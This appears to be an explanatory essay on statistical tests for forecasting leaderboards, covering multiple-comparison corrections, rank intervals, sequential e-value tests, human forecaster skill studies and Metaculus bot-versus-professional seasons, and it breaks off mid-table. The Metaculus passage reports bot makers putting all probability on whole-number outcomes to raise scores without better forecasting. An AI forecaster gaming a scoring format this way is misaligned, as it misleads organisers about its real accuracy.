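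Because step 2 keeps each question's results together, entrants that tend to succeed and fail on the same questions also do so in the artificial contests. This correlation can substantially lower the threshold for significance. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a single entrant needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors. The best of 100 entrants needs 3.28 if their leads are independent, but only about 2.4 if the leads have a correlation of 0.9. The Bonferroni correction, a cruder method, divides the 5% by the number of entrants and requires 3.29 standard errors in both cases.

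If the questions themselves are correlated, step 2 has to use the cluster or block bootstrap described earlier.

#### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

The Reality Check loses power when the field includes bad entrants, because it runs artificial contests in which they are as good as the benchmark. Suppose ten serious contenders have leads over the benchmark with a standard error of 1 point. Another 90 entrants are far worse than the benchmark and more erratic, with a standard error of 3 points. If the leads are independent, the best contender needs a lead of about 9.8 points to pass the Reality Check. Without the 90 bad entrants, it would need only 2.6.

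In 2005 the economist Peter Hansen proposed a test with the same null hypothesis and two changes. It divides each lead by its standard error, so erratic entrants no longer dominate the maximum. It also leaves clearly bad entrants bad in the artificial contests. An entrant is clearly bad if it trails the benchmark by more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, where n is the number of observations. For 200 questions, the cutoff is 1.8 standard errors. In the example, the threshold falls back to about 2.6 points.

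Both tests give one p-value for the whole field, so a rejection means that at least one entrant beats the benchmark. To find out which ones do, an analyst can use a stepwise method by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf. The *Module Reference* for arch, a Python statistics library, describes it as closely related to Hansen's test, except that it returns a set of superior models. The analyst selects every entrant above the threshold, calculates a lower threshold for the rest, and repeats until no more entrants pass. This method keeps the chance of wrongly including even one entrant at about 5%.

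#### The model confidence set, with five entrants

Many leaderboards have no natural benchmark. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) describes a method that doesn't need one. It produces a set of entrants that contains the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The method first tests the hypothesis that all the remaining entrants have the same expected loss. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the method removes the worst entrant and tests again. It stops at the first test that doesn't reject, and the remaining entrants form the set.

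Suppose five entrants have average Brier scores of 0.150, 0.152, 0.157, 0.168 and 0.185, and each average has a standard error of 0.005 from luck that the entrant doesn't share with the others. One version of the test measures how far the worst remaining entrant's score is from the average score of all remaining entrants. It then divides that difference by the difference's standard error, which is 0.005 × √(1 − 1/m) when m entrants remain.

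| Entrants remaining | Average loss | Worst entrant | Its distance from the average, in standard errors | 5% threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.1624 | E (0.185) | 5.05 | 2.33 | Remove E |
| A, B, C, D | 0.1568 | D (0.168) | 2.60 | 2.24 | Remove D |
| A, B, C | 0.1530 | C (0.157) | 0.98 | 2.13 | Stop |

The 95% model confidence set is A, B and C. The thresholds in the table come from the normal distribution because the example has equal, independent errors. With real data, both the standard errors and the thresholds come from a bootstrap, which resamples whole questions for the same reason as in the Reality Check.

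The p-value of the last test is about 0.48, which is too high to justify removing C. This doesn't show that A, B and C are equally good. If the averages stayed the same, nearly five times as many questions would be enough to remove C. Hansen and colleagues point out that more informative data produce a smaller set, so a leaderboard on which 40 entrants "could be the best" may have too few questions.

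#### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Avoiding even one false positive becomes much harder as the number of tests grows. Among 527 tests on ForecastBench, for example, about 26 would be significant at the 5% level by luck if every true difference were zero. Someone who wants a list of promising entrants may accept a few false positives, as long as most of the list is correct.

In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the differences declared real. Each test has an ordinary null hypothesis, such as equal predictive accuracy between one entrant and a benchmark. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/m, the next with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. The largest p-value within its limit counts as a discovery, as do all the smaller ones.

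Here are the six smallest of ten p-values (the other four are above 0.2):

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Declared real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |

Under this procedure, four differences are significant. The difference with the third-smallest p-value is included, even though that p-value is above its own limit, because the fourth-smallest is within its limit. Without any correction, all six differences would be significant, and with the Bonferroni correction, only two would be.

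The procedure uses only the p-values, so it can't take advantage of correlation between entrants. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive correlation, which are plausible when many entrants face the same benchmark. The guarantee is less clearly justified when every pair of entrants is compared. A stricter version has a guarantee that holds under any correlation, but it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.9 for ten tests and 5.2 for 100.

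Even where the guarantee holds, it describes an average over many contests. False discoveries tend to occur together when entrants are strongly correlated, so if the benchmark does badly by chance, dozens of entrants may seem to beat it at once. The procedure also needs p-values that already account for correlated questions, because it does not correct invalid ones.

#### Confidence intervals for ranks

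The developer of an entrant in seventh place may want to know which places it might truly hold. Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed confidence intervals for this and applied them to social mobility in neighbourhoods and school achievement across countries. *csranks* (2024), a paper on software for the method, explains how to build them.

The analyst calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the chosen entrant and each of the others, making the intervals wide enough that they all contain the true differences in 95% of contests. If an interval lies entirely above or below zero, one of the two entrants is clearly better. If b of the p entrants are clearly better than the chosen one and w are clearly worse, its rank is between b + 1 and p − w. This method needs no preliminary hypothesis test, although each interval that excludes zero amounts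 to rejecting the hypothesis that the two entrants are equal.

To get intervals that are correct for every entrant's rank at once, the analyst has to cover the differences between all pairs, which makes the intervals wider. For the five entrants above, the results are:

| Entrant | Average loss | In the model confidence set? | 95% interval for this rank alone | 95% intervals for all five ranks together |
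|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | Yes | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| B | 0.152 | Yes | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| C | 0.157 | Yes | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| D | 0.168 | No | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| E | 0.185 | No | 4–5 | 4–5 |

D's interval in the last column includes first place, although the model confidence set excludes D. Finding the possible winners is easier than placing all five entrants, so the same data can give a more precise answer. *csranks* also describes stepwise refinements that can shorten the intervals, and a way to find every entrant that might belong in the top three or top ten.

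These intervals usually rely on a bootstrap, so their 95% guarantee holds for large samples. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) constructs intervals that are also valid in small samples, but only for counts such as the number of survey respondents who support each political party. The paper's intervals remain valid when parties are exactly tied.

### Why contests reward risk

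An entrant can also choose answers that make luck matter more to its result. Paleka and colleagues mention the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said they chose their answers to maximise their chance of winning. The winner estimated that chance by dividing the probability that a set of forecasts would be accurate by the number of competitors making similar ones.

Paleka and colleagues show why this works with a small mathematical example. A secret flip of a fair coin decides which of two biased coins to use, one that lands on heads two thirds of the time or one that does so one third of the time. Three forecasters predict a long series of flips of the chosen coin, without seeing any results until the end. The honest forecaster always gives heads a 50% chance, which is the correct probability given what the forecasters know. The other two gamble on the secret flip, one by always saying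 67% and the other by always saying 33%.

| Forecaster | Expected logarithmic loss per flip if the coin favours heads | If it favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 67% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Always 33% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected loss but rarely wins, because one of the gamblers has always guessed right. It comes first only if between 41.5% and 58.5% of the flips are heads, which happens in about 18% of contests with 20 flips and 4% of contests with 100. More flips reduce its chance of winning because they show more reliably which gambler guessed right.

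In a real contest, the secret flip could be a presidential election that affects many of the questions. If an organiser tests many AI models with different political biases, the model in first place is likely to be one whose bias happened to match the result, even if nobody gambled on purpose. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters bet consistently on one outcome, because their answers to related questions are often inconsistent.

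They propose testing forecasters over several separate periods. The date of the forecasts has to change too, so that each election is uncertain in only one period. In the coin example, suppose each period has many flips and a gambler picks a side at random for each period. The gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time over one period, 19% of the time over five and 5% of the time over ten. This protects an honest forecaster well against one gambler, but if 100 gamblers pick their sides independently, the chance that at least one beats the honest forecaster over ten periods is above 99%.

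Risk can also pay when the questions have no shared cause. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* simulates a tournament of ten independent yes-or-no questions with four kinds of forecaster:

- ten skilled forecasters who report what they believe
- ten equally skilled forecasters who push all their probabilities a little towards 0% or 100%
- five equally skilled forecasters who take the question closest to 50% and answer it with 0% or 100% at random
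- ten unskilled forecasters

Over 10,000 tournaments, the five forecasters who gambled on one question reached the top five most often. The unskilled forecasters came next, because their large errors were sometimes lucky. The honest skilled forecasters did worst. Answering a fair coin flip with 0% or 100% worsens the expected Brier score on that question from 0.25 to 0.5, but half the time it earns a perfect score of 0, and only forecasters with very good scores reach the top five.

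In another simulation, a forecaster who knew the exact probability distribution of each answer competed against 30 others on five numerical questions. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting those distributions honestly, and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of them. The gain from distorting the forecast on a single question became much smaller after about ten questions.

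The same paper suggests awarding prizes by lottery, with better scores earning more tickets. If the expected prize rises in proportion to a proper score, the prize gives forecasters no reason to gamble. But if the number of tickets hardly depends on the score, they have little reason to work hard, and if the number rises too steeply near the top, they again have a reason to gamble. A lottery also can't remove the prestige of coming first, which may still encourage gambling.

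### Leaderboards that update every night

Many leaderboards add results as questions resolve. A developer can check the p-value every morning and announce a victory on the first day it falls below 0.05. Each check is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. The table gives the error rates for two equally good forecasters, with a two-sided 5% test and equally spaced checks on a growing set of independent questions.

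| Number of checks | Chance that at least one is significant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

An analyst who checks the results enough times over a long enough period is practically certain to see one entrant wrongly declared better. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts and found that a one-sided t-test at the 5% level gave a false difference 12% of the time when the analyst could also stop after 150, 300 or 450 forecasts.

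#### Betting against a hypothesis

Henzi and Ziegel replace the p-value with an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis at odds that give no expected profit if it is true. If the capital grows large, the hypothesis is probably false.

Suppose B says 50% on every question, A says 70%, and the null hypothesis is that B's forecasts are at least as good as A's. Under the Brier score, the two are equally good if the true probability is 60%, halfway between them. A bet on A can therefore multiply the capital by 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 if the event happens and by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 if it doesn't. At a true probability of 60%, the expected multiplier is

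0.6 × 1.167 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1

If the true probability is lower, B is better and the gambler expects to lose money. If it is 70%, as A says, the expected multiplier is 1.04.

After ten questions, of which seven resolve as yes, the capital is 1.167⁷ × 0.75³ = 1.24, which is very weak evidence against B. The usual threshold is 20, because if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. This follows from a 1939 result by the mathematician Jean Ville. The method suits a nightly leaderboard because the analyst can check after every question, stop at any time, or continue after a disappointing result without the error rate rising above 5%.

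The protection reduces power. If the true probability is 70% on every question, a one-sided t-test planned in advance needs about 130 questions to detect A's advantage with 80% power. The e-value needs about 200, although it sometimes reaches 20 much sooner. The analyst must also decide how much to bet before seeing each outcome. Betting too much can ruin the gambler even when A is better. In this example, doubling the stakes would make the capital shrink in the long run.

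#### What a rejection means

Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is that B is at least as good as A on every occasion. Rejecting it shows only that A was better at least once. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A powerful test will reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, although most people would prefer the rival.

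Choe and Ramdas test whether one forecaster is better than another on average up to the current date. They also provide a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each date. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true average gap between the forecasters up to its date. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability of containing the true gap only for one date chosen in advance.

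The method doesn't assume that the loss differential is stationary, so the gap between forecasters can drift, jump or change sign. The forecasters can also learn from each other. The score must be bounded, so the Brier score works directly but the logarithmic score needs an adjustment. Because the method assumes so little, it can show only that A has been better. Predicting that A will stay better requires assuming that the future will resemble the past.

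Choe and Ramdas compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds had the lower average Brier loss, but the difference was tiny, between 0.0006 and 0.0027 according to the 95% confidence sequence. The e-value against the hypothesis that the odds were no better was 2,979, which is very strong evidence. The threshold was 40 instead of 20 because the test looked for a difference in either direction.

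The two kinds of test can give different results. For rain forecasts at Frankfurt airport, Henzi and Ziegel's method gave strong evidence that one statistical technique sometimes beat another, while Choe and Ramdas's gave too little evidence that it was better on average.

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. In the simplest version, where the variation has a known limit, an interval tuned to be as narrow as possible at a particular sample size is still about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary one. Matching the ordinary interval's width takes about 2.4 times as many questions.

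#### Questions that resolve late

The gambler's capital can be multiplied from one question to the next only if each bet settles before the next one is placed. Forecasting questions often stay open for months, so many bets are pending at once.

If every forecast is made h periods ahead, Henzi and Ziegel split the questions into h series, so that each question resolves before the next forecast in its series. They multiply the e-values within each series and then average the h results. This remains valid but wastes much of the evidence. With the 70% and 50% forecasts above, the capital typically grows by about 2% per question, so 240 questions, each resolved before the next was asked, would turn 1 unit into about 180. If the questions were asked monthly and each took a year to resolve, they would form 12 series of 20, and a typical series would reach only 1.5.

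Stopping early is also harder, because the analyst can't cancel bets that are still pending. Henzi and Ziegel solve this by claiming a result only if the e-value would stay above the threshold however the pending questions resolve. According to Choe and Ramdas, finding a powerful method for the average gap is an open problem when outcomes arrive late.

When many questions are asked at the same time, the analyst can average their e-values within the round and multiply the averages across rounds. An average of e-values is still an e-value, however strongly the questions are correlated. In the earlier election example, A said 60% and B said 40% on 20 policy questions, and 16 policies went ahead after a Republican victory. Suppose each bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 for a yes and 0.5 for a no. Multiplying the results as if the questions had come in sequence gives 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 41, which looks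 like strong evidence for A. Averaging them gives 1.3, which is weak evidence, as it should be from a single election.

A nightly leaderboard with many entrants has to allow for both repeated checks and selection. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) adapts the model confidence set to this situation. A simple way to compare 100 entrants with a benchmark is to raise the threshold from 20 to 100 × 20 = 2,000. The chance that even one entrant no better than the benchmark ever reaches 2,000 is then at most 5%, whatever the correlation between entrants. In the example with 70% and 50% forecasts, the capital typically takes about 140 questions to reach 20 and about 350 to reach 2,000.

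## Are the rankings of human forecasters more than luck?

Volunteers who forecast world events well one year usually do well the next. There is much weaker evidence of lasting differences in accuracy among professional economists, except for a minority who are persistently bad.

### Economists against their own average

*Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2020) uses Bloomberg's survey, in which banks and other firms predict US economic figures shortly before their release. The data run to 2019 and cover 14 variables, including inflation, unemployment and housing starts. Depending on the variable, between 38 and 153 firms had made at least five forecasts.

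The paper compares each firm's squared errors with those of two benchmarks: a simple statistical model that predicts each figure from its previous value, and the average of all the firms' forecasts. It first tests each firm separately, using a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level. It then uses a bootstrap test related to White's Reality Check, at the 10% level for each variable, to account for the number of firms. There are 1,273 comparisons with each benchmark over the 14 variables.

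| Significant result | Separate tests | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Firm beats the simple model | 696 | 205 |
| Firm loses to the simple model | 15 | 0 |
| Firm beats the average forecast | 28 | 2 |
| Firm loses to the average forecast | 410 | 47 |

Many of the firms beat the simple model, so they clearly have some skill. But the separate tests found only 28 wins over the average forecast, while luck alone would produce about 64 if every firm were exactly as accurate as that average. The two wins that survive the correction are also weak evidence, because 14 tests at the 10% level can easily produce one or two false winners.

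When Qu and colleagues tested all the monthly variables together, one winner remained. It disappeared when they required at least 25 forecasts from each firm. They also averaged each firm's results across variables, and none of 121 firms significantly beat the average forecast, while 36 were significantly worse.

In separate tests of 17 calendar years, at least one firm beat the average forecast in three. After correction, this was true of two years, with Commerzbank beating the average in 2018 and JP Morgan in 2019. These tests take the year's shocks as given, so a firm could win through one good judgment about the economy that improved its forecasts of many variables.

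The average forecast is hard to beat because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose two economists predict growth of 1% and 3%, and growth turns out to be 2.2%. Their squared errors are 1.44 and 0.64, but the average forecast of 2% has a squared error of 0.04. An economist can therefore be more accurate than most rivals and still be less accurate than their average forecast. We need to compare economists with each other to find out whether some are better than others.

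### Shuffling the forecasts

D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, did this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey that began in 1968. They studied 309 people's forecasts of output and inflation up to 2009, for the current quarter and a year ahead. The average person took part for 20 quarters.

They divided each squared error by the average squared error in that quarter, so that forecasters weren't penalized for taking part in a difficult quarter. A forecaster's score is the average of these ratios, and lower is better. They then randomly reassigned the forecasts within each quarter and recalculated everyone's score, repeating this 1,000 times. The reassigned scores show how much the scores of equally skilled forecasters would differ by chance.

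These scores are for predictions of current-quarter output by forecasters who took part at least ten times. Each luck range contains 90% of the reshuffled results for that position.

| Position in the ranking | Actual score | Luck range | Actual score without the worst fifth | Luck range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.32 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.41 | 0.32–0.56 |
| Top 5% | 0.50 | 0.53–0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59–0.69 |
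| Top 25% | 0.66 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Worst | 6.74 | 1.96–3.36 | 2.17 | 1.64–2.54 |

The worst forecaster was far worse than bad luck could explain. D'Agostino and colleagues suggest that some participants may not take the survey very seriously. Once they removed the worst fifth of forecasters, the best forecaster's score was within the range that luck could produce for both variables at both horizons. They conclude that most participants are about equally good.

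That conclusion seems a little too strong. Even without the worst fifth, the forecaster at the 25% mark did better than the luck range in all four cases. Removing the worst scorers also removes some people who were only unlucky, which should make equally skilled forecasters look more alike than the reshuffled ones. But reshuffling breaks up runs of related errors, so the luck ranges may be too narrow, especially for overlapping year-ahead forecasts. The better economists plausibly differ a little in skill, but this test can't establish that they do.

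Earlier studies ranked 24 organisations that predicted US output and inflation from 1977 to 1982. D'Agostino and colleagues report that the first of these studies used the wrong variance formula, and that with the right one the differences between the organisations weren't significant even at the 10% level. The Cleveland Fed's *Mirror, Mirror, Who's the Best Forecaster of Them All?* (2007) examined economists' year-ahead forecasts since 1983 and found that those who did better than average in one year were no more likely to do so again than chance would suggest.

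### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world politics and economics. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 forecasters who had taken part in both of the first two years of a forecasting tournament and made at least 30 predictions. The average person tried 121 of the 199 questions. Because people chose their own questions, Mellers and colleagues standardised the Brier scores within each question.

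The 100 best and 100 worst forecasters were picked out after the first 25 questions had closed, when they had tried only about 15 questions each on average. If their early scores had been pure luck, the two groups would have done about equally well on the other 174 questions. Instead they differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations of the scores on a question. That is a big gap, since people's overall averages had a standard deviation of only 0.29.

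Other researchers have calculated how strongly forecasters' results in one season correlate with their results in the next. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects several of these correlations, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives another. The most recent is in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, which appeared in 2026 but reanalyses the same tournament.

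| Source | Results compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Atanasov and Himmelstein | Leaderboard ranks in successive seasons | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Atanasov and Himmelstein | Ranks by prediction-market earnings in successive seasons | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| AI Impacts | Performance in one year and the next | 0.65 |
| *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* | Accuracy in successive seasons, adjusted for participation | 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71 |
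| Atanasov and Himmelstein | Accuracy on two random halves of each person's questions | 0.74 |

If luck in one season is unrelated to luck in the next, and scores vary equally in both, the correlation between the two seasons' scores is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people. An average correlation of 0.70 would mean that 70% of the variance comes from these differences. A forecaster who is one point above average this season should then expect to be 0.7 points above average next season. With the leaderboard correlations, the expected lead would be about 0.4 points.

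### Did the superforecasters fall back?

The project selected the top 2% of forecasters after each season as superforecasters. In a normal distribution, the top 2% are on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, their average should fall to about 1.6 the following year.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters didn't regress towards the mean in either of two successive years. AI Impacts reports some regression, with roughly 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. Both can be true, because a group can keep its high average while some of its members lose their status.

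But the organisers had also put the superforecasters in elite teams. Earlier in the project, they had randomly assigned ordinary volunteers to work alone or in teams, and the teams were more accurate. The superforecasters' later results therefore reflect both the skill that got them selected and the benefits of working in their teams. With a correlation of 0.65 alone, only about a quarter of the top 2% would stay in the top 2% the next year, so the teams, or an easier standard for keeping the title, probably account for some of the 70%.

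### What a second season adds

As the earlier election example showed, a single season can't reliably separate skill from a lucky lean.

If forecasters led only because they guessed the last election correctly, their lead should disappear the next season, when there are new shocks. The correlation between the two seasons' rankings should then be close to zero.

Comparing forecasters' scores on random halves of the same set of questions gives weaker evidence of skill. If a shock affects 20 questions, a random split will usually put about ten of them in each half, so the same lucky guess raises both scores. This may be one reason the correlation between halves is higher than the correlations between leaderboard ranks.

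Persistence doesn't prove skill, either. Forecasters who always bet against dramatic change will all do well in two quiet years. Having hundreds of forecasters does little to rule out this kind of luck, because they all face the same few seasons, and the 2026 study has only three pairs of successive seasons. The tournament covers a wide range of topics, so one lucky habit is less likely to explain all of the persistence, but a longer record would be better evidence.

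### Skill or effort?

Lasting differences between forecasters can also come from habit. The project scored forecasts every day a question was open, so people who followed the news and revised their forecasts had an advantage over people who answered once and never updated.

Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 people who forecast alone. How often a person updated had a correlation of 0.98 across random halves of their questions, and frequent updaters were more accurate. Accuracy was also more consistent for a person's last forecast on each question (0.83) than for their first (0.68). Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest this is because the last forecast partly reflects updating effort. But updating can't fully explain the consistency in accuracy, because the correlation was 0.68 even for first forecasts, which people make before any updating.

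In the study by Mellers and colleagues, people also kept their experimental condition in the second year if it still existed. Accuracy correlated 0.30 with being in a team and 0.17 with training in probability. Together, these conditions, which the organisers had assigned largely at random, account for about 12% of the variance in scores (0.30² + 0.17²).

Rankings also depend on how skipped questions are scored. The project's leaderboard gave people the median score on questions they skipped, which pulled those who answered few questions towards the middle. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* multiplies a person's average accuracy by the share of questions they answered. Two people with the same average accuracy, 0.4 on its scale, would score 0.36 and 0.08 if one answered 90% of the questions and the other 20%. If each keeps answering the same share, the same gap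 will return next season.

The adjustment makes sense because averages over few questions are noisy, and multiplying them by a small share brings them closer to zero. But the correlation of 0.70 then measures the persistence of accuracy and participation together, not of judgment alone. That may be the right measure for an organiser who wants to recruit useful forecasters, since reliable effort is valuable.

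The essay *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* similarly argues that choosing the top scorers also selects people who put in more effort. It adds that in a later tournament, CSET Foretell, another team's relative Brier score was four times better than the "top forecasters" team's.

### The M competitions

The M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, mostly rank statistical methods rather than people's judgment. The third, M3, tested methods on 3,003 series of business, economic and other data. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a simple method called Theta won, which combines a linear trend with a smoothed average of past values.

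The organisers of the M3 forecasting competition published their conclusions without formal significance tests. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) ran these tests in *The M3 Competition* and found that some methods were significantly better than others. They also confirmed that complex methods were no more accurate than simple ones. But they judged that M3 had not proved one of its best-known conclusions, that a combination of methods is more accurate than the individual methods it combines.

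*The M3 competition* tests every method against the best one and against the mean, adjusting for the number of comparisons. R-bloggers' *Accuracy of forecasting methods* explains an equivalent procedure, which ranks the methods on each series, averages each method's ranks, and puts an interval around each average. The intervals are built so that two methods differ significantly if their intervals don't overlap.

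The large number of series makes small differences detectable. With 24 methods and 3,000 independent series, two average ranks differ significantly if they are about 0.7 places apart. With 24 economists and only 24 independent quarters, the gap would have to be more than seven places. The M3 series aren't fully independent, since many come from the same economies, so the gap needed there is larger than 0.7.

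In M4, the next competition, five of the top six entries combined forecasts in some way. That fits the original claim about combinations, but it isn't a significance test, and similar entries can all benefit from the same luck.

The sixth competition asked teams to forecast how shares and funds would rank by their returns, and to invest accordingly. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that 38 of 163 teams forecast better than a simple benchmark over the year, and three did so in all 12 months. If each month had been an independent coin flip, the chance that any team would beat the benchmark in all 12 would have been about 4%. The three perfect records are good evidence of some skill, although the benchmark was naive.

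Forecasting skill didn't seem to help with investing. Of the 163 teams, 38 beat the benchmark at forecasting, 47 beat it at investing, and 11 beat it at both. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, we would expect about 11 teams (38 × 47/163) to beat it at both. No team's investments beat the benchmark in every month.

### Why the answers differ

One reason is the number of questions. If a person's scores on two different questions have a correlation of r, and luck is otherwise unrelated, the share of variance in an average over k questions that comes from lasting differences is

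kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, each random half contained about 21 questions per person and the correlation between halves was 0.74, which implies an r of about 0.12. The last column shows a hypothetical group whose members are more alike.

| Questions per person | Lasting share if r = 0.12 | Lasting share if r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 9% |
| 20 | 73% | 29% |
| 100 | 93% | 67% |

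Twenty questions are enough to identify many of the good forecasters in the first group, but not in the second. Economists are probably more like the second group, because they have similar training and, as Qu and colleagues point out, similar data and methods. The Good Judgment Project accepted almost anyone with a bachelor's degree, so its volunteers varied more in knowledge, effort and interest.

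Economists also make similar errors because they share information. In most quarters of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, nearly everyone erred in the same direction. Comparing forecasters cancels the error they have in common, but leaves little to show who is better. Economic variables also rise and fall together, so a firm that predicts one recession correctly may look good on many of them. Questions about elections, wars and debt ratings around the world provide more independent tests of judgment.

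The studies also use different benchmarks, since most of the Good Judgment results compare people with other people, while Qu and colleagues test whether anyone can beat the average forecast. Qu and colleagues recommend that decision makers use that average whenever they can, instead of relying on one economist with a good record. In the Good Judgment data, past records were useful for choosing whose forecasts to average. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* took the first 30 forecasts on each question, ranked them by the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season, and kept only the top third or two thirds. This was one of the selection methods that most clearly improved on averaging all 30.

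## Do results between AI systems and human forecasters survive the tests?

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions, and cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. Both are weak evidence for this claim. Metaculus's bot tournaments are better evidence, because a team of bots and a team of professionals have answered the same questions in six seasons.

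### Six seasons of professionals against bots

Each team has ten members. On yes-or-no questions the team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities, and on numeric questions it is the average of their distributions. Since early 2025, Metaculus has picked the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions that the professionals didn't answer. This prevents luck on individual questions from both putting a bot on the team and raising the team's score, but luck with an event that affects many questions could still do both, because the two sets of questions come from the same weeks.

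The scores are head-to-head points per question, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column gives the design effect that would make a significant result insignificant, which is the squared ratio of the score to half the width of the interval.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value | Design effect that would overturn the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
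| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.08 | Not significant |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 | 2.8 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 | 5.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 | Not significant |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 | Not significant |

(The summer interval is a reconstruction from the p-value that Wilson reports, assuming about 100 questions.)

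Three of the six results are significant, and all three favour the professionals. The Q3 2024 result is fragile. With about 100 questions, it would lose significance if the loss differentials had an average correlation of just 0.001 beyond what Metaculus's lower weights for related questions that year already account for. It is also not significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests, which requires a p-value below 0.008.

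The two results from 2025 survive that correction, but common shocks could overturn them too. An average correlation of about 0.02 would be enough to overturn the first, and about 0.05 the second. Nobody can estimate such a correlation from a single season.

A test on season averages avoids the problem because it allows for any correlation within a season. The first four seasons average −14.5, with a standard error of 2.6. The t-value is −5.5 with three degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.01. So the professionals were better in 2024 and early 2025, and the four seasons together are stronger evidence of this than any single season.

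The scores fell from about −10 to about −20 over those four seasons, but Metaculus pointed out that the true score might have been −15 throughout. The four scores vary about as much as they would by chance if the true score were constant (chi-squared = 3.6 with three degrees of freedom, p = 0.3).

In spring 2026, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. A sign test on that count gives a p-value of about 0.01, but this doesn't show that the professionals were more accurate. A more confident forecaster tends to score slightly better on most questions and much worse on a few. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, someone who says 5% will outscore someone who says 10% nine times out of ten, even though 10% is the more accurate forecast.

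The type of question may matter too. The spring bots trailed the professionals by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on numeric ones. The format of numeric questions can favour bots. Metaculus explains that when only whole numbers are possible, some bot makers put all their probability on them, which raises their scores without better forecasting. A person drawing a curve on a screen can't easily do the same. Metaculus converts such questions to a fairer format when it notices them. Without the numeric questions, the professionals led by about 2.8 points on the remaining 72.

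### Did the bots catch up?

Between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, the bot team's score rose by 18.8 points. The two seasons had different questions, so the standard error of the change is √(4.3² + 1.8²) = 4.7. That gives a 95% interval from 9.5 to 28.1 and a p-value of about 0.0001. It would take a design effect of about 4 in both seasons to widen the interval enough to include zero.

The questions had changed in the meantime. Multiple-choice questions, on which bots had done worst, fell from 17 of 93 to 9 of 99. The effect of this is easy to calculate:

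| Question type | Bots' score, Q2 2025 | Questions, Q2 2025 | Questions, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | 55 | 63 |
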